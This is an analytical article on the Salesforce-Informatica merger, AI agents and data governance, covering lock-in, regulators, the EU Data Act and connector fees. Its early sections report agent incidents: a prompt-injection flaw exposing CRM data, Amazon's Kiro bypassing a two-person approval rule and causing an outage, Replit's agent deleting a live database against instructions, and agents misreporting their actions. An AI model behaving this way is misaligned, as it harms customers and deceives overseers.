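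Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce had put fixes in place by 8 September 2025 and that the flaw became public on 25 September. A central fix restricted where agents could send their output but did not change the quality of the data.

So far, researchers have demonstrated prompt injection far more often than it is known to have caused harm. It accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks that Wang, Alam and colleagues counted, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm.

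The fourth case is **a wrong action taken on correct data**. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies 695 incidents. In one, Amazon's agent Kiro was supposed to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's extensive access rights, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve such changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Better data would not have supplied the missing approval. The researchers conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how a company deploys the agent.

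In another incident, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, despite instructions to change nothing. Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated this case with current models. The models wiped the live database in about half of the runs when the software tests used it, but in none of 15 runs when the tests used a temporary database and the live one was out of the agent's reach.

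### Lineage and audits

Lineage helps a company find out what went wrong, but doesn't by itself prevent harm. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, an agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply and the order of its actions passed the checks, and only the customer's final loyalty balance, 310 instead of 155, revealed the error. With lineage, the company could trace that balance back to two checkouts, but only after the second had gone through. To prevent the second checkout, the system would have needed a rule that rejects repeats.

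A rule can use lineage before an agent acts. For example, the shop could use lineage to identify any address that a program had copied from an old order, and block cheques to that address.

Companies also need audit records that don't depend on the agent's own account. Wang, Alam and colleagues judged harm by the final state of files, databases and messages because agents had misreported their actions in several incidents, including the one at Replit.

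### What surveys of data leaders measure

Vendors often use surveys to argue for governance. One widely quoted figure comes from Informatica's survey of 600 data leaders, published in January 2026. According to the press release, 76% say their company's AI governance "does not completely keep pace" with employees' use of AI. That figure could include companies whose rules cover nearly everything. It also concerns AI governance, which is broader than the data governance Informatica mainly sells.

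Other descriptions of the figure sound worse. Informatica's *CDO Insights 2026* (2026), the page offering the full report, says governance "has not kept pace". In VentureBeat's *The trust paradox killing AI at scale*, the 76% admit that their governance frameworks "can't keep pace".

Half of the respondents who had adopted agents named data quality as a major obstacle to deploying them, and 57% of all respondents saw unreliable data as a barrier to moving AI projects from trial to regular use. These answers are useful evidence of what holds projects back but weaker evidence about harm, because an agent that a company holds back over poor data makes no errors with customers.

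Both companies behind the survey have a commercial interest in the results. Informatica sells governance tools, and the sponsor, Deloitte, sells advice on data and AI. The respondents run data departments, so they may also favour larger data budgets. Of the companies surveyed, 86% plan to spend more on data management. The published highlights include no count of harmful agent errors and no breakdown of their causes.

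## Market consolidation, neutrality and vendor lock-in

A company that wants governed data for its agents has to buy the tools from someone, and one of the largest suppliers now belongs to a company that sells agents. Critics of the merger raise three concerns that are easy to confuse:

- **Consolidation** means that fewer independent companies own the products in a market.
- **Vendor neutrality** is a supplier's practice of serving competing platforms on equal terms.
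- **Vendor lock-in** is the state in which leaving a supplier costs a customer more than a better or cheaper rival would save.

Market consolidation, loss of neutrality and vendor lock-in can each occur without the others. Informatica had a reputation for neutrality before the merger, but a customer with ten years of matching rules in its software could still be locked in. Two neutral suppliers can merge and stay neutral. A supplier can also favour its owner's platform while its customers can still leave cheaply.

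### Similar deals and the remaining suppliers

ServiceNow's purchase of data.world, agreed in the same month as Salesforce's deal, was probably much smaller. Techzine's *ServiceNow acquires data.world to make data AI-ready* cites a 2022 estimate that valued data.world at $350 million. In December 2025 IBM agreed to pay about $11 billion for Confluent, whose software streams data between systems as it changes. In all three cases, a company that sells its own platforms agreed to buy a data software vendor whose products worked with many other companies' platforms.

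Fivetran copies data from business applications into data platforms, where dbt Labs' software prepares it for analysis. The two companies announced an all-stock merger in October 2025 and completed it on 1 June 2026 (Green, 2026, *Fivetran + dbt Labs Complete Merger to Create the Data Infrastructure*). Fivetran had already bought two smaller data companies, Census and Tobiko, according to TechTarget. These deals also reduced the number of independent suppliers, but unlike Salesforce, the combined company has no CRM of its own to favour.

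Independent suppliers are merging partly because the big platforms now offer the same functions. Snowflake and Databricks have their own tools for loading data, as the venture investor Tunguz points out in *Why was the Fivetran-dbt merger all but inevitable?* BARC described similar pressure on Informatica from cloud providers that build basic data management into their platforms. So even if Informatica had stayed independent, its customers would not have been guaranteed a stable supplier.

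Customers still have alternatives. BARC and HFS Research named most of these companies as Informatica's competitors in 2025:

| Best known for | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| Catalogs and governance | Collibra, Alation |
| Data quality | Precisely, Qlik |
| Master data | Semarchy |
| Moving data and connecting systems | Boomi, SnapLogic, Workato, Qlik, Fivetran with dbt Labs |

HFS also listed Talend, but Talend is now part of Qlik. Semarchy released a product in September 2026 that publishes master data to Microsoft Fabric, an analytics platform, according to *Semarchy Publishes Intelligent Data Products and Semantic Context to Microsoft Fabric* (2026).

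Most of these suppliers are strongest in one or two areas, so a customer that replaces all of its Informatica products may need several contracts. It also can't be sure its new suppliers will stay independent.

### How regulators cleared the merger

Informatica's overlap with Salesforce's MuleSoft looked like a possible obstacle to the merger, as the title of MLex's *Salesforce-Informatica iPaaS overlap could lead to US antitrust scrutiny* suggests. The companies filed for US approval on 24 June 2025, and the waiting period was due to end on 24 July unless they refiled or the authorities asked for more information, according to MLex's *Salesforce, Informatica filed regulatory paperwork June 24, US SEC filing says* (2025).

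The review continued past that date, but the US authorities ended it on 26 August without taking action. The Federal Trade Commission's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2025) lists the deal without giving reasons.

Andreas Mundt, president of Germany's competition authority, explained its approval by saying that Salesforce was only acquiring a portfolio that some rivals already had, and that several competitors had similar assets and AI strategies (MLex, *Salesforce’s Informatica acquisition cleared in Germany*, 2025). In Austria, neither of the two authorities responsible asked the Cartel Court to examine the merger, and the companies were free to complete it there from 29 August (Austrian Federal Competition Authority, *Salesforce, Inc.; Informatica, Inc*, 2025).

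Mundt's reasoning addresses consolidation, but it is less reassuring for customers who want a neutral supplier, because rivals with similar portfolios may also have platforms to promote. Having other suppliers to choose from also doesn't make switching cheap for existing customers.

### What it costs to leave

Suppose switching from Informatica to a rival would cost a customer $1.2 million, and the customer compares costs over three years. The rival must save it more than $400,000 a year to make the switch worthwhile. If the rival would save it only $300,000 a year at current prices, Informatica can raise its annual price by almost $100,000 before the customer would save money by switching.

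The result depends heavily on the assumptions. All the figures here are invented, and the rival saves $300,000 a year in every row:

| Situation | Cost of moving | Planning period | Yearly saving needed | Room for a price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.2 million | 3 years | $400,000 | Almost $100,000 |
| Customer plans further ahead | $1.2 million | 5 years | $240,000 | None, leaving already pays |
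| AI halves the cost of moving | $600,000 | 3 years | $200,000 | None, leaving already pays |
| New links to Agentforce must be rebuilt | $1.5 million | 3 years | $500,000 | Almost $200,000 |

The merger changed none of these numbers on the day it closed. Integration makes a single owner attractive, but lock-in grows as a customer adopts the joint products, because switching would also mean replacing the connections between them.

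Discounts can have a similar effect. If the customer would lose a $50,000 annual discount on its Salesforce licences by dropping Informatica, the rival in the first row would have to save the customer more than $450,000.

AI may help customers by making migration easier. BARC expects agents to automate tasks such as matching fields between systems and designing data pipelines, which are a large part of many migrations.

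Salesforce also has a reason not to raise Informatica's prices as far as it could, because a customer that resents the bill may buy fewer CRM licences or choose another company's AI agents.

### Why rules and lineage are harder to move than data

A company can easily export Anna Keller's three customer records as a table, but the rules that identify them as one woman are harder to move. Another product may calculate the similarity of names and addresses differently, so the same threshold of 0.85 may join different records. The company may also need to transfer thousands of individual decisions made by staff, such as marking Keller and her sister as two people.

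The company therefore has to test the new rules against the old results. If it has a million customer records and the two products give different results for 10,000 pairs, checking them at three minutes per pair takes 500 hours.

A catalog links each definition to tables, owners, quality checks and access policies, so moving definitions involves more than copying text. The new catalog may have no equivalent for some of these links, and agents that look up terms in the old catalog must be connected to the new one.

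Lineage history is also hard to replace, because a new tool can scan today's data flows but can't observe how a program copied Keller's address two years ago. If the company also rebuilds its pipelines in the new product, the lineage record may break on the day of the switch. The company may then have to keep the old lineage for audits, and possibly pay for the old software while it does.

### What the EU Data Act changes

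The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, makes it easier for customers in the EU to leave cloud services, including software as a service. Providers can require at most two months' notice before a switch begins. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete its part, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days isn't technically feasible. Providers may currently charge only what the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it at all.

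The act also entitles customers to export their data, including metadata that their use of the service produced. That should cover a company's own definitions and probably much of its data lineage. The right to export doesn't cover the supplier's trade secrets or protected technology, such as the algorithm that scores matches.

Suppose the supplier's switching charges make up $60,000 of the $1.2 million in the example. Without them, the rival would still have to save the customer more than $380,000 a year. The customer must still pay for most of the work, and the act doesn't forbid penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. The rules generally don't cover software on a customer's own machines, which matters for Informatica's older products.

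In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some customised services under older contracts. Customers with such contracts should check whether the change has taken effect.

### Informatica's neutrality since the merger

BARC warned in 2025 that Informatica could lose its position as the "Switzerland of data", a supplier with balanced partnerships across the major cloud providers. Salesforce's software increasingly competes with those providers' own services, and BARC feared that this would strain the partnerships and make it harder for customers to use several clouds. It also saw a risk that Salesforce would tailor Informatica's tools to its own users. HFS was more concerned about lock-in, which it described as the trade-off for having fewer suppliers to manage.

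Clarke, in *When one deal closes, another one opens…*, tells Informatica's customers that its independence is "now gone" and expects its prices and product development to favour Salesforce. Clarke writes for Qlik, a competitor that wants those customers. Buckley (2026), writing for Workato, another competitor, makes a similar case in *Salesforce Buying Informatica* and predicts aggressive bundling. Buckley's article is dated July 2026 but still describes the merger as awaiting approval, so it is poor evidence of what Salesforce did after closing.

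Buckley expects Salesforce to speed up the retirement of PowerCenter, Informatica's older software for moving data. However, Clarke notes that support for version 10.5 was due to end on 31 March 2026 and that this was already forcing customers to make decisions when the merger closed. The deadline is therefore weak evidence of Salesforce's plans.

TBR made a forecast that is easier to test. It expected that under Salesforce, integrations between Informatica and Microsoft "will likely be deprioritized". Microsoft is a demanding test of neutrality because it sells both a competing CRM and a platform for building agents. Yet Informatica has kept announcing new integrations:

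- **November 2025:** One day after the merger closed, Informatica (2025) announced that it was connecting IDMC to Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents. Most of this work must have begun before Salesforce took over.
- **March 2026:** Informatica made it easier to copy data from more than 300 sources into Fabric and opened a new Azure site for IDMC in Switzerland, according to Salesforce's *Informatica Expands Microsoft Collaboration with Open Mirroring Support for Microsoft Fabric* (2026).
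- **May 2026:** Informatica made its tools available to agents in Foundry and added a way to send only changed records to Fabric, according to StorageNewsletter's *Informatica World 2026* (2026).
- **November 2026:** Informatica announced integrations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant and Teams, and more governance functions for Foundry and Fabric, according to the Japanese-language report クラウド Watch's *Informatica、Microsoftとの協業を拡大、エンタープライズデータを「Microsoft Copilot」「Microsoft Foundry」に提供* (2026).

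Moore (2026) reports in *Salesforce and Microsoft team up for 'Copilotforce'* that Salesforce also moved closer to Microsoft in November 2026 with a partnership called Copilotforce.

TBR's forecast has not held up so far, because Salesforce would put a large part of Informatica's business at risk by neglecting the customers it shares with Microsoft. Informatica and Microsoft had more than 1,000 joint customers in November 2025, according to *Informatica integrates AI platform with Microsoft Foundry*, or about a fifth of the 5,000 Informatica customers BARC counted.

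The Foundry integration relies on headless IDMC. A developer finds Informatica's MCP servers in Foundry's tool catalog and connects them to an agent. The agent can then search the company's metadata, verify an address or identify a customer. The shop that owes Keller a refund could run its agent on Microsoft's platform and still check her details with Informatica.

This makes the shop less dependent on Agentforce, since it can replace the agent platform and keep its matching rules. It still can't replace Informatica without rebuilding those rules, and leaving Informatica may become harder if agents on several platforms come to rely on IDMC.

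Informatica could remain technically open while Salesforce still put its own customers first. For example, Informatica could release new Microsoft integrations every few months while most of its engineers worked on Salesforce's Data 360. The release dates available so far don't suggest strong favouritism, since Informatica's extension for publishing golden records to Databricks was ready before the planned integration with Data 360. It would be a clearer warning sign if important functions reached Salesforce's platform a year before they reached other platforms.

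There is less evidence on prices. Neither Clarke nor Buckley gives an example of a customer whose renewal price rose after the merger. Informatica's sales have stayed at roughly $5 million a day, which is evidence against a steep general increase, but customers on multi-year contracts may not have renewed yet.

Microsoft customers benefit from being able to buy IDMC through Microsoft's marketplace, because qualifying purchases count towards their Azure spending commitments. The most useful evidence would compare renewal offers to similar Informatica customers with and without other Salesforce products.

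### The dispute over connector fees

Salesforce also controls how other suppliers reach the data in its CRM. The Information reported that in 2025 Salesforce told Fivetran to route its connections through AppExchange or risk losing access to customers' data (summarised in Morgan, 2025, *Fivetran vs. Salesforce Dispute*). Fivetran competes with Salesforce's subsidiary Informatica in moving data, so Salesforce now sets the terms of a rival's access to CRM data.

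Fivetran's chief executive, George Fraser, refused, arguing that the change would "inconvenience all customers". He called the demand commercial, not technical. Fivetran could still reach the data through more complicated workarounds. Several other software companies said Salesforce was seeking much higher fees, in some cases before their contracts had expired. One executive reported a demand for eight times the previous fee and agreed to pay because the company's product depended on the data.

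Salesforce gives security as its reason. Tyler Carlson, its head of product, told Salesforce Ben that the company had audited connected apps because of a wave of attacks through outside suppliers, and found partners operating outside its programme.

Connected apps pose a real security risk because each holds a token, a digital key that lets it read a customer's data without a person logging in. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens from Drift, a sales chat tool, and used them to copy data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce installations. In November, Salesforce cut off apps made by Gainsight after suspicious activity involving their connections.

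These thefts justify stricter checks on apps, but they don't explain how much Salesforce charges. Carlson acknowledged that Salesforce had changed its connector prices in 2025, for the first time since the programme began in 2016. Salesforce says the fee covers the cost of secure infrastructure. Both sides may be partly right, since the programme can make connections safer and also bring in more money. Comparing the new fees with the cost of vetting and serving the apps would help settle the question.

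These fees are separate from Salesforce's 15% share of app revenue, though some accounts of the dispute confuse the two. Morgan explains that the 15% applies only to native apps, which suppliers build on Salesforce's own platform. A company like Fivetran, which connects from outside, would pay a tiered fee. Salesforce calls this fee "flat", but Carlson said it also scales with usage and volume, so it could rise if customers replace one nightly copy of their data with agents that query it all day.

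Some partners are content with the AppExchange programme. Copado and Gearset, which sell tools for Salesforce developers, say membership brings them customers and credibility.

Salesforce isn't alone in raising prices for data access. Brad Cline of the software company SolarWinds said in Nihill's *Are API costs rising?* that some charges for moving data and connecting systems had doubled in recent contracts. The contracts weren't necessarily with Salesforce, but Cline expected similar increases from it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has also raised prices. Cline advises using fewer suppliers and keeping data within one provider's systems where possible, which can save fees now but raises the cost of leaving later.

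In August 2026 Salesforce introduced AIforce, which makes its data and workflows available to any agent through MCP and other interfaces. This gives customers more technical ways to access their Salesforce data than they had in 2025, but they still need to check what each one costs. They should also ask whether Informatica pays the same connector fee as Fivetran. If it doesn't, Salesforce can make its subsidiary look cheaper by charging Fivetran.

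### The limits on Slack data

Slack offers a precedent for how Salesforce may treat a product after acquiring it. In June 2025 Salesforce restricted the use of Slack data to train AI models, Morgan reports. The change affected Glean, whose AI software searches a company's messages and documents and competes with Salesforce's AI products. Glean later said it would register its app in Salesforce's partner programme to regain access, which meant accepting Salesforce's fees.

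Limits on training can protect customers, because workplace messages often contain confidential information. But they also give Salesforce influence over which AI products can use its customers' messages. Salesforce imposed the limits about four years after it bought Slack, and it has owned Informatica for only one year.
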